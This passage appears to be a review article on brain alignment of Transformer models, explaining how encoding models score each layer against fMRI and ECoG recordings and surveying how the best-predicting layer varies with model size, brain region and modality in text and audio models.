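# Brain alignment of text, audio and vision Transformers: does the best-predicting layer depend on the modality?

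## How a model's layers are scored against brain activity

Brain alignment is the measured similarity between activity inside an artificial neural network and activity in a brain that receives the same stimulus. In a typical experiment, people listen to a story in a brain scanner. Researchers run the same story through a language model and use regression to predict the scanner's readings from the model's internal activations. The predictions are better than chance for networks that take text, audio, images or video. A network's *modality* is the kind of input it takes.

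A Transformer is a stack of layers, and some layers predict brain activity much better than others. In text models, the best layer is usually somewhere in the middle of the stack. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 brain-scanning studies, supports this pattern. Findings conflict on whether the best layer in audio and image models is at the same depth. Several steps in the scoring calculation can each change which layer scores best, so it is hard to judge the conflicting findings without knowing how the layers were scored.

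### What comes out of a layer

Most of the networks in this research are Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A Transformer cuts its input into pieces called tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,600 in the largest. A layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. Within the layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The result goes to the next layer, and the smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers. The vectors that leave a layer are called its activations.

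In a text model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In GPT-style models, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In a speech model such as Microsoft's WavLM or OpenAI's Whisper, each vector represents a slice of sound, typically a fiftieth of a second long. A vision Transformer divides a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and computes one vector for each patch.

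A text model receives a story as a transcript, already separated into written words, while a speech model receives the sound and has to build anything resembling a word in its own layers. A layer a third of the way up may therefore serve a different function in each model.

### What the recordings pick up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change in areas where neurons have been active. It is precise to a few millimetres in space and about a second in time (Williams and Henson, 2018, *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*). A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, the smallest volumes of tissue that a scan measures (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*).

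Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields from the same brain currents. Both track brain activity millisecond by millisecond. But skull and tissue blur the electrical signal, so EEG shows only roughly where it arose. MEG locates the source more precisely, to within a few centimetres.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) is precise in both space and time because surgeons place the electrodes directly on the brain, but only patients who already need the operation can take part. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, published recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine people being monitored for epilepsy, sampled at least 512 times a second. Doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons, so an average over the electrodes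 reflects the tissue they needed to monitor.

The location of a voxel or electrode matters because different parts of visual cortex respond to different features. Visual signals first reach the cortex at the back of the head, in areas V1 and V2 (early visual cortex), where neurons respond to local properties such as edges. Higher visual cortex lies further along the visual pathway and contains patches that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed this division with a joint regression on brain activity recorded during silent film clips. A description of the motion in each part of the screen predicted activity in early and motion-sensitive areas, while labels for the objects and actions in the scene predicted activity in the category-specific areas.

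Hearing is organized similarly. Primary auditory cortex, on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, is sensitive to sound frequencies. Non-primary auditory cortex surrounds it and responds more to complex sounds such as speech. The language network lies beyond these areas. It is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that responds to both writing and speech. In *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions*, an fMRI study of people who both read and listened, the areas active in both tasks lay mostly inside this network. Its exact outline varies from person to person, so researchers either locate it in each person with a short test or use a map such as the one in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022), which is based on more than 800 people.

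In the podcast recordings, Zada and colleagues found that plain acoustic features predicted early auditory cortex better than GPT-2's vectors did from the onset of each word, although GPT-2's vectors gave the highest scores at most electrodes.

### From activations to an encoding score

An *encoding model* is a regression, usually linear, that predicts the brain's response to a stimulus from a network's activations to the same stimulus. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, 22 of which use encoding models. To compare layers, researchers fit an encoding model for each layer, with separate weights for every voxel.

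In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used nearly the same procedure for text and speech models. In their fMRI experiment, three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For the text models, they fed in the transcript with at least 256 tokens of context for every word and kept each layer's vector at the last token. For the speech models, they cut the audio into 16-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart and again kept each layer's last vector.

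The vectors come much faster than the scans, so the several vectors for each scan have to be reduced to one. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), who present *LITcoder*, a software library for such experiments, give the rates as three to four tokens a second and one scan every 1.5 to 2 seconds. Cheng and colleagues use a Lanczos filter, a weighted average centred on the time of the scan. Other groups take a plain average or a sum, or keep only the last token before the scan. Binhuraib and colleagues tried all four methods with GPT-2 on three datasets of people listening to stories. The filter, the average and the sum scored about the same, and the last token alone scored lower throughout.

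Then there is the slowness of blood. Its response peaks about six seconds after the stimulus, as Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, point out, so a scan mostly reflects words that the listener heard some time ago. The delay also varies across the brain. Instead of fixing it in advance, researchers give the regression several delayed copies of the vectors side by side. If h(t) is the vector for scan t, the predictors that Cheng and colleagues use for that scan are

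x(t) = [h(t−1), h(t−2), h(t−3), h(t−4)]

With a scan every two seconds, this window covers the period from two to eight seconds before each scan. A layer with 768 numbers per token then supplies 3,072 predictors, 768 for each of the four delays, and the regression gives each its own weight. In tests by Binhuraib and colleagues, the gain from longer windows levelled off at 9 to 12 seconds for two of the datasets and somewhat sooner for the third.

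The same filter and a similar set of delays work for films, as in *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers* (2023). Experiments with photographs usually skip the resampling, because each picture has a single estimated response. For ECoG, which has no blood delay to correct, Cheng and colleagues fit a separate regression at each of 128 time offsets, from two seconds before a word starts to two seconds after, and keep the best.

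The regression itself needs some restraint. With thousands of predictors, many of them close to duplicates, ordinary least squares would fit the noise in the training data along with the signal. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large weights. For one voxel, it finds the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (y(t) − x(t)·w)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

where y(t) is the voxel's reading at scan t. The solution has a closed form,

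ŵ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

in which X stacks the predictors for all the scans, y stacks the readings, and I is the identity matrix. At α = 0 this is ordinary regression, and a larger α pulls the weights towards zero. Researchers pick α by cross-validation: they fit on one part of the training data, check the predictions on the rest, and keep the value that does best. The search can be wide. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), it covers 15 values between 1 and ten billion, separately for each voxel.

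Finally, the researchers use the fitted weights to predict brain activity for stories that were not used in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measured activity. This correlation is the *encoding score*. A score of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between the two, and 0 means no linear relation. The test scans must also be separated in time from the training scans, because neighbouring scans resemble one another. Binhuraib and colleagues got much higher scores when they assigned scans to training and test sets at random than when they used unbroken blocks of time, and the difference had nothing to do with the quality of the model.

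### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would score below 1. When someone hears the same story repeatedly, the readings vary because of the scanner, the person's breathing, or a wandering mind. An encoding model predicts the same response each time, so it can account only for the part of the activity that repeats. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score any model could reach given this variation, and researchers estimate it from repeated presentations. In Cheng and colleagues' study, for example, listeners heard one test story ten times and two others five times each.

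Ceilings vary widely between recording methods. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), where "multimodal" refers to the recording methods, lists average ceilings for eight datasets of responses to pictures. The largest monkey dataset, recorded with electrodes in the visual cortex, has a ceiling of .98. The Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection in which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs, has a ceiling of .55. One MEG dataset has a ceiling of .35, and two EEG datasets have ceilings of .30 and .49. A raw score of .30 can therefore be modest on one dataset and close to the maximum on another, so many researchers divide scores by the ceiling before comparing them.

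Dividing by the noise ceiling cannot change which layer scores highest for a single voxel, because every layer's score is divided by the same number. It can change which layer scores highest on average across voxels with different ceilings.

### The layer profile and its peak

A *layer profile* is a plot of the encoding score against the layer number. The layer with the highest score is the best layer for a stated brain region or set of regions. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers convert the layer number to *relative depth* by dividing it by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.5. The total depends on which layers researchers choose to count. Whisper, for example, has one stack of layers that processes sound and another that writes text. Cheng and colleagues use only the sound-processing stack, whose top layer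 is halfway through the whole model.

Suppose a model has five layers, and a study scores them on equal numbers of auditory and language voxels:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | .2 | .4 | .6 | .8 | 1.0 |
| Auditory voxels | .20 | **.24** | .22 | .18 | .15 |
| Language voxels | .05 | .09 | .14 | **.16** | .15 |
| Equal average | .125 | .165 | **.18** | .17 | .15 |

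The auditory voxels peak at layer 2 and the language voxels at layer 4, but the average across both groups peaks at layer 3. A study that reported only the average would therefore give a middle layer as the best, even though it is not the best layer for either group.

The best-scoring layer then depends on the mix of voxels. The average peaks at layer 2 if three quarters of the voxels are auditory, and at layer 4 if three quarters belong to the language network. Dividing scores by their noise ceilings can also shift the peak, though less visibly. If the ceiling is .60 for auditory voxels and .20 for language voxels, the division moves the peak of an average over equal numbers of each from layer 3 to layer 4, even though the raw scores are unchanged.

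This could be mistaken for an effect of modality. One laboratory might test an audio model on auditory cortex and report a best layer at a relative depth of .4, while another tests a text model on the language network and reports .8. They could get these results even if both models had exactly the profiles in the table.

A text model's best layer can depend on the brain region. Binhuraib and colleagues compared two small text models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with brain activity in people listening to stories. In both models, layer 0, the word vectors before any Transformer layer has processed them, best predicted activity in primary auditory cortex. Layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 5 of Pythia best predicted activity in the language network. Cheng and colleagues place the best layer of their text models between 40 and 70% of the way up, but they average over roughly 90,000 voxels across each person's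 cortex, so that range combines results from different regions.

The peak layer is also unreliable when the profile is flat. In the table, layers 4 and 5 differ by only .01 for the language voxels, so a little noise could reverse their order. Gokce and colleagues measured how much this matters for image models by comparing layer profiles from the Natural Scenes Dataset with profiles from a second fMRI dataset. The layers' scores and rankings both agreed closely. When the comparison was with electrode recordings from monkeys, the scores for early visual areas still agreed fairly well (a correlation of .77), but the rankings agreed much less (.54). The best-scoring layers were in broadly the same range of depths for both sources, but the exact peak differed. Species and recording method both change in that comparison, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible.

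Gokce and colleagues also choose each best layer using only the training data, then score it on the test data. Choosing it on the test data would inflate its score, especially in models with many layers, because more layers mean more chances for one to come out ahead by luck.

### RSA and CKA

Some studies compare a layer with a brain region using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which doesn't require fitting a regression. RSA measures how different the layer's activations are for every pair of stimuli, does the same for the brain region's responses, and then correlates the two lists of differences. *A multivariate comparison of electroencephalogram and functional magnetic resonance imaging to electrocorticogram* (Ebrahiminia, Cichy and Khaligh-Razavi, 2022) used 125 pictures, which gives lists of 7,750 entries, one for each pair of pictures. Because only the pattern of differences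 matters, RSA can also compare fMRI with EEG, or either one with a network.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) likewise builds one table of similarities between stimuli for the layer and another for the brain region, using products of the activation vectors. It then measures how much the two tables overlap, normally on a scale from 0 to 1.

An encoding model fitted by regression can give heavy weight to a few useful directions in a layer and little or no weight to the rest. Standard RSA and CKA do not reweight the layer. A layer that contains the right information among much else can therefore score well with regression and poorly with RSA, which is one reason two studies of the same model can find different best layers.

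### Four possible answers

The best-predicting layer may depend on the *modality*. Audio models would then peak at a different relative depth from text models, even when both predict the same voxels and had similar training. There is some reason to expect this, because a speech model may use its early layers to extract words from sound, while a text model receives the words as input.

The best-predicting layer may depend on the brain region. Neuroscientists have long described sensory processing as a sequence from simple to complex, and a network's layers also form a sequence, so early brain areas might match earlier layers and higher areas later ones, a pattern called region-layer correspondence. If region alone determined the best layer, models of different modalities would peak at the same relative depth for a given region. The apparent differences between modalities would then arise because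 researchers usually test audio models on auditory cortex and image models on visual cortex. The result for GPT-2 and Pythia already shows that region matters within a text model. It does not show whether modality matters as well, because Binhuraib and colleagues scored their speech models only at the final layer.

The training objective may also affect which layer best predicts brain activity. A text model usually learns to predict the next word, while WavLM learns to fill in masked stretches of speech and Whisper learns to transcribe speech. Activations near the top of a network tend to specialise in what its output requires, so the best-predicting layer could be near the top in one model and lower in another of the same modality. A fair test of this would compare models that take the same input but have different training objectives.

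Finally, the best layer may depend on how it is measured. The choice of voxels, the averaging, the recording method and the metric can each change which layer of the same model scores highest.

The four answers can all be partly true, and a text model and an audio model from separate studies usually differ in several of these ways at once. The most informative experiments test both models on the same recordings, region by region, and report every layer's score along with the peak.

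## Text models: how far the best layer moves within one modality

The best-predicting layer varies widely among text models. In one set of recordings, it was about three quarters of the way up a small model and mostly within the first quarter of a large one. Model size has the biggest measured effect, but the amount of text the model receives and the brain region also matter. So if a text model and an audio model have different best layers, modality is a plausible cause only if the difference is larger than those among text models.

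### Middle layers and the number of preceding words

In 2019, Toneva and Wehbe reported that the middle layers of Transformers predict brain activity best. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, shown one word every half second. They gave the same words to three multi-layer models: BERT, a 12-layer Transformer that learns to fill in masked words; Transformer-XL, a 19-layer Transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text; and ELMo, an older recurrent network with two layers.

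They fitted an encoding model for each layer, then checked whether its predictions matched two stretches of text to the correct stretches of brain activity, each 20 scans long. They used this test instead of the encoding score. Guessing would be right half the time.

They also varied how many of the most recent words each model received. With more than 15 words, the middle layers did best in all three models. The deepest layers improved sharply over about the first ten words and then got worse. Only Transformer-XL kept improving as the context grew. Two studies of the same model can therefore find different layer profiles if one uses short phrases and the other uses whole pages.

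Toneva and Wehbe used "middle" loosely. ELMo has only two layers, so its first counted as the middle one, and they gave no exact peak for the other models. When they needed a single middle layer, they used layer 7 of BERT and layer 11 of Transformer-XL, both at a relative depth of .58.

*Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) tested newer models on the same eight readers as Toneva's earlier work. It compared three Transformers (Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama3.2-1B), the state-space model Mamba-1.4B, and Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid of the two designs. A state-space model has no attention and instead reads the text in order, updating a summary of fixed size. All five models have between one and two billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

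The researchers gave each model between 1 and 640 words of context, averaged the encoding scores over seven language-related regions, and sorted the layers into early, middle and late groups. The middle group scored significantly higher than the other two at every context length above one word. This held for all five models, including Mamba, so attention isn't necessary for a middle-layer peak. However, the groups are too broad to tell a peak at a relative depth of 0.4 from one at 0.6.

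The middle layers' scores kept rising up to 640 words of context, whereas earlier models' scores had levelled off or declined beyond about 500. To find out why, Proietti and colleagues compared each layer's activations after 5 words of context with its activations after 640, measuring how much brain activity each set explained that the other did not. The share that only the 5-word activations explained was unusually large in the late layers. This suggests that late layers lose detail about the last few words when given a long text, although brain activity still reflects that detail. The middle layers lost less of this detail and had the largest share that only the 640-word activations explained.

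Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026), in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, used fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers who talked from inside the scanner with someone outside it. They gave their models between 1 and 32 seconds of the preceding dialogue. In their main model, a Japanese version of Llama-3.1, the average score across the cortex peaked at intermediate layers both when people spoke and when they listened. Scores rose as the model received more of the preceding dialogue.

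### Exact peaks in GPT-2 XL and Llama

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, reported brain alignment scores for every fourth layer of two models. Their fMRI data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories, and they used about 5,000 language-network voxels per person. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, peaked at .310 in layers 20 to 24, a relative depth of .42 to .50. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, peaked at .341 in layers 12 to 16, a relative depth of .38 to .50.

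GPT-2 XL's best-predicting layers have nearly equal scores. The scores below come from close reconstructions of the activations and are within about .01 of the scores from the original activations.

| GPT-2 XL layer | 4 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 36 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | .08 | .25 | .42 | .50 | .75 | .92 |
| Encoding score | .195 | .258 | .297 | .304 | .261 | .198 |

The middle layers clearly predict better than those at either end, but the exact best layer is uncertain. Layers 20 and 24 differ by only .007, while the 95% confidence interval around the peak runs from .278 to .342. The best layer could also be one that the researchers didn't test.

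In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, an ECoG study, the peak of GPT-2 XL falls in the same range. At electrodes over the inferior frontal gyrus, part of the language network, the average score for words that the model had predicted correctly peaked at layer 22, a relative depth of .46.

Guo and colleagues also looked for the reason by training a sparse autoencoder on each sampled layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list (16,384 features for GPT-2 XL). Many features respond to something recognisable, such as relative pronouns or words for emotions. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, and two graduate students checked a sample.

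The layers that best predicted the brain had the largest share of features for meaning. At layer 0, 55% of the features responded to the form of words and 8% to their meaning. The share for meaning rose to 41% at layer 24 and fell to 22% at layer 44, where the largest group, 37%, tracked the model's certainty about the next word. At layer 24, the features for meaning alone predicted the brain with a score of .285, or 94% of the score for all features. A regression on all the other features scored .189.

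One proposed explanation for why language models predict brain activity is that the brain, like the model, constantly predicts the next word. If this were the main reason, the last layers, which are best at predicting the next word, should also be best at predicting brain activity. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* compares the layers of two smaller GPT-2 models and finds that layers nearer the middle predict brain activity better.

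### Larger models peak earlier

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, tested how the best layer changes with model size. They used the podcast ECoG recordings described above, made while patients listened to one 30-minute story of about 5,000 words. They analyzed 160 left-hemisphere electrodes in eight patients, selected because fixed word vectors reliably predicted their activity.

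The models came from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2) and had 82 million to 70 billion parameters and 6 to 80 layers. Each model received as much of the preceding story as fit in its context window. For every layer and electrode, the researchers kept the best score across 161 time offsets.

The most detailed comparison covers four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text. The smallest, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, predicted brain activity best about three quarters of the way up. In the largest, GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, the best layer for most electrodes was in the first quarter.

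For each of the four families, Hong and colleagues also fitted a line of the form

best relative depth = a + b · log(number of parameters)

The slope b was negative, so larger models peaked earlier. Because the relation is logarithmic, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters moves the peak as far as going from 1 billion to 10 billion. The slope varied between families, so no single correction for size works for all of them.

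The shift is much smaller when measured in layers than in relative depth. Three quarters of the way up a 12-layer model is layer 9, and the first quarter of a 44-layer model ends at layer 11. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large model needs about as many layers as a small one to build the representations that match the brain, and that the representations in its additional layers then diverge from these. If so, some of the difference between large and small models comes from measuring depth relative to model size.

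The best time offset for each electrode hardly changed between the smallest and largest GPT-Neo models, so the shift in layers does not seem to come from larger models matching earlier or later brain activity.

This evidence comes from only one short story and eight patients. The four GPT-Neo models also differ in more than size, because GPT-NeoX splits text into tokens differently from the other three. Training data may matter as well. López-Cardona and colleagues report that OPT models peak about three quarters of the way up and LLaMA models relatively early, and that the researchers who compared them attributed the difference to LLaMA's larger training set.

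### Differences between language areas

The best layer also varied with electrode location. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, electrodes on the superior temporal gyrus, close to auditory cortex, had earlier best layers than electrodes on the inferior frontal gyrus, as region-layer correspondence predicts. This pattern became progressively less clear in the two middle-sized models.

In GPT-NeoX, the order appeared only when Hong and colleagues restricted the analysis to electrodes whose best-predicting layer was in the first half of the model. The average relative depth of that layer was then .22 in the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, .30 further forward, and .31 at the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe. In the inferior frontal gyrus, it was .30 in Brodmann area 45 and .37 in area 44.

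The range across areas is .15, less than a third of the shift between the smallest and largest models. Electrodes within the same area also varied a lot, with standard deviations of .11 to .18, and only six electrodes were at the temporal pole. So the order fits region-layer correspondence but is weak evidence for it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) argues more broadly that a few regions with different best layers are not enough to show that a model's depth mirrors the organisation of the cortex, because that would require a coherent pattern across the whole brain.

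Results conflict for primary auditory cortex. Binhuraib and colleagues found that layer 0 of GPT-2 and Pythia predicted it best. In the dialogue experiment, Nakagi and colleagues found that scores there were high at every layer of Llama-3.1 while people listened, and rose again in the last tenth of the model. The two studies differ in language, task and model size. Scores that are high at every layer also have no well-defined peak, so I would not put much weight on either result alone.

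The best layer also depends on which moment of the brain's response researchers score. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, 2025) used recordings fast enough to follow the response to each word while people listened to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers matched later ones. An fMRI scan blurs these moments together.

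### Input embeddings as a baseline

Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, question whether a model's layers add much to its input embeddings. They compared the input embeddings (layer 0) with the output of the last layer, using data from three people who each heard the same story ten times. In the voxels with the most repeatable responses, the input embeddings of the small GPT-2 scored .39 to .42, while its last layer scored .16 to .18. LLaMA models also did worse at the last layer than at the input. For BERT and similar models, the last layer was usually as good as the input embeddings or better.

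Liu and Kobayashi did not test any middle layers, so their result doesn't contradict the middle-layer finding. They also fed in each two-second segment of the story separately, so the last layer had almost no context.

The test was lenient because the researchers trained the regression on half of the repetitions of the same story and tested it on the other half. With 3,072 predictors and only 291 time points, the GPT-2 regression could score well partly by learning how each voxel responds at each moment of that story, whatever the vectors represent. Guo and colleagues tested on stories that they had left out of the training data, and layer 0 of GPT-2 XL scored about .12, compared with .30 at layer 24.

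The choice of regression can hide differences between layers. When Liu and Kobayashi replaced ridge regression with a recurrent network, which can learn nonlinear relations over time, every model scored between .40 and .45, and the gap between the input and the last layer almost disappeared.

### The spread among text models

The table converts the reported peaks to relative depth.

| Model | Layers | Recording | Best layer | Relative depth | Source |
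|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12 | fMRI, reading | Middle (layer 7 as example) | about .58 | Toneva and Wehbe |
| Transformer-XL | 19 | fMRI, reading | Middle (layer 11 as example) | about .58 | Toneva and Wehbe |
| Five models of 1–2 billion parameters | Varies | fMRI, reading | Middle group | No exact figure | Proietti and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | fMRI, listening | 20–24 | .42–.50 | Guo and colleagues |
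| GPT-2 XL | 48 | ECoG, inferior frontal gyrus | 22 | .46 | *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | fMRI, listening | 12–16 | .38–.50 | Guo and colleagues |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 12 | ECoG, listening | About 9 | about .75 | Hong and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 44 | ECoG, listening | 11 or lower at most electrodes | .25 or lower | Hong and colleagues |

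The best layer's relative depth ranges from .25 or lower to about .75, a spread of at least half the model. Both extremes come from the study of model size. The other studies range only from .38 to .58, and the upper figure comes from layers that Toneva and Wehbe chose as examples. The studies also differ in their stimuli, brain regions and scoring, and López-Cardona and colleagues advise treating such depth effects as qualitative patterns.

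An audio model that peaks at .7 would therefore look unusual beside GPT-2 XL or Llama-3.1-8B, but not beside the smallest GPT-Neo. Many speech models are closer in size to that GPT-Neo than to Llama, so anyone who compares modalities without accounting for size could mistake an effect of size for one of modality.

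## Audio models: which ones best predict auditory cortex, and from which layers

No single audio model is best at predicting auditory cortex, because the ranking depends on what the listeners heard. When people listen to a podcast, the largest versions of the speech models Whisper, WavLM and HuBERT predict brain activity about equally well. When people hear short everyday sounds, networks trained on a mixture of speech, music and noises predict it better than networks trained on speech alone. Within each model, the best layer is usually earlier for primary auditory cortex than for the areas around it, as region-layer correspondence predicts.

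### Nineteen networks and 165 everyday sounds

Early studies each tested a few audio networks on different brain recordings, which made their results hard to compare. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 networks on the same two fMRI datasets. One dataset came from eight people and the other from 20, half of them highly trained musicians. Everyone heard the same 165 two-second clips of everyday sounds, including speech and music, in the silent gaps between the scanner's noisy scans.

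Nine of the networks were public engineering models. They included three speech recognisers, a network that separates overlapping voices, one that writes captions for sounds, and one that labels audio clips. Only four of the nine were Transformers. The researchers trained the other ten networks, using two convolutional designs, the 9-layer CochCNN9 and the 50-layer CochResNet50. A convolutional network slides small filters along its input instead of using attention. Both designs start with a fixed simulation of the inner ear.

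The baseline was a bank of hand-designed, untrained filters that respond to how fast sound energy changes over time and across frequencies. Neuroscientists had used it for years as a standard model of auditory cortex.

The clips lasted two seconds, which is short compared with the blood response that fMRI measures, so the researchers used one value per voxel for each clip and averaged each layer's activations over the clip. They fitted a ridge regression on 83 clips, tested it on the other 82, and repeated this for ten random splits. They scored predictions by squared correlation, corrected for noise so that the ceiling was 1 for every voxel. For each voxel, they chose the network's best layer on some splits and scored it on different ones.

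All ten in-house networks and five of the nine public ones predicted auditory cortex better than the filter bank. The other four public networks did worse, so a network can do well at an engineering task and still predict auditory cortex worse than a few hand-made filters. Most of the networks explained 60 to 75% of the variance that any model could explain. The three speech recognisers (wav2vec 2.0, S2T and DeepSpeech2) scored below all of the main in-house networks. Only two public networks matched the in-house ones, and both had learned to label clips from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube soundtracks.

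When the researchers shuffled the learned weights within each layer, every network predicted auditory cortex less well than the filter bank. The shuffled networks had just as many layers to choose from, so the original networks' advantage over the filter bank comes from training. RSA ranked the networks similarly, but even the best networks scored only slightly above the filter bank and far below the noise ceiling.

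Tuckute and colleagues also checked whether the better networks simply gave the regression more to work with. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality,

ED = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is proportional to how much the activations vary along the i-th of a set of independent directions. If all the variation lies along one direction, ED is 1, and if it is spread evenly over ten, ED is 10. Values ranged from about 1 to 65. Layers with higher dimensionality did tend to predict better, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

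### Background noise and training tasks

The public networks differ in design, data and objective, so we cannot tell from their scores why some of them failed. The in-house networks allow a fairer test, since Tuckute and colleagues trained both designs on each of five objectives: recognising words, recognising speakers, labelling AudioSet sounds, classifying music by genre, and the first three tasks together.

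The original word and speaker training used speech with background noise. When the researchers retrained both designs on the same speech without the noise, predictions got worse for both tasks, both designs and both groups of listeners. This was true of predicted responses to pitch and music as well as speech. Engineers usually train speech recognisers on clean recordings, which may be one reason the three public ones did poorly.

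To see what each task contributed, the researchers used six components that an earlier study had extracted from the voxel responses. Each component is a pattern of responses across the 165 clips, and adding the six in different proportions reproduces most of each voxel's response. One component responds mainly to sounds with a clear pitch, one to speech and one to music.

Networks trained to recognise words or speakers generally predicted the speech component best, while those trained to label AudioSet sounds best predicted the pitch and music components. These networks were all trained on the same clips and differed only in the labels they had to produce, so the training objective explains the difference. Networks trained to classify musical genre, which used other recordings, predicted even the music component less well than those trained to label AudioSet sounds. Tuckute and colleagues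 suggest that a network can tell some genres apart by whether anyone is singing or talking, a cue that may have little effect on the music component.

Networks trained on three tasks at once predicted each component about as well as the best single-task network for that component, so the three-task CochResNet50 was the best of the 19 models overall.

### Speech models tested on stories

The poor result for wav2vec 2.0 was unexpected, because two studies from a year earlier, both of people listening to stories, had found that it predicted brain activity well.

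The two studies focused on self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the sound. For example, wav2vec 2.0 picks the right code for a masked slice from a set of candidates, and HuBERT predicts which category of sound the slice belongs to.

*Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) compared APC, wav2vec, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, four self-supervised models trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. Six people each listened to more than five hours of stories during fMRI, with one ten-minute story kept for testing. Each model's best layer predicted cortical responses better than acoustic filters or a description of how the speaker produced each phoneme. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also beat Deep Speech 2, which was trained on the same amount of speech with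 transcripts.

Of the audio models, HuBERT scored highest across the cortex and within auditory cortex. Although it had learned from sound alone, its score across the cortex was close to that of word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent the meanings of words. It scored higher than word embeddings in auditory cortex.

Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, tested how much speech a model needs to predict brain activity. They trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 600 hours of speech, roughly what an infant might hear while learning a language. They then measured how well it predicted fMRI data from 412 people (351 English speakers, 33 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers) who listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language. For comparison, they trained other versions on non-speech sounds, on a foreign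 language, and on the listener's language with phoneme labels.

The table gives each version's score on the English-language stories as a percentage of the noise ceiling. Heschl's gyrus contains primary auditory cortex. The superior temporal sulcus, which is lower on the temporal lobe, and the inferior frontal gyrus are involved in later stages of speech processing.

| Training of wav2vec 2.0 | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal sulcus | Inferior frontal gyrus | Whole cortex |
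|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 66.9% | 21.8% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| Non-speech sounds | 71.0% | 26.9% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Speech in another language | 73.0% | 29.1% | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| Listener's language, with phoneme labels | 74.2% | 29.8% | 21.2% | 18.3% |
| Listener's language, no labels | 74.4% | 31.3% | 22.8% | 18.8% |

Scores rise as training gets closer to the listener's own experience, but most of the gains are small. An untrained network reaches 90% of the fully trained network's score in Heschl's gyrus and 70% in the superior temporal sulcus. A high score in primary auditory cortex is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about speech. Labels did not help, so a lack of labelled data probably doesn't explain the weak results of speech recognisers on everyday sounds.

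In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) found a clearer effect of language in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. They trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin. English and Mandarin speakers, none of whom understood the other language, listened to sentences in both. The researchers scored the models on the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of non-primary auditory cortex that responds strongly to speech. They divided each model's R² by that of a baseline built from the sound's frequencies, loudness, pitch and phonetic features, so a score of 1 means the model only equals the baseline.

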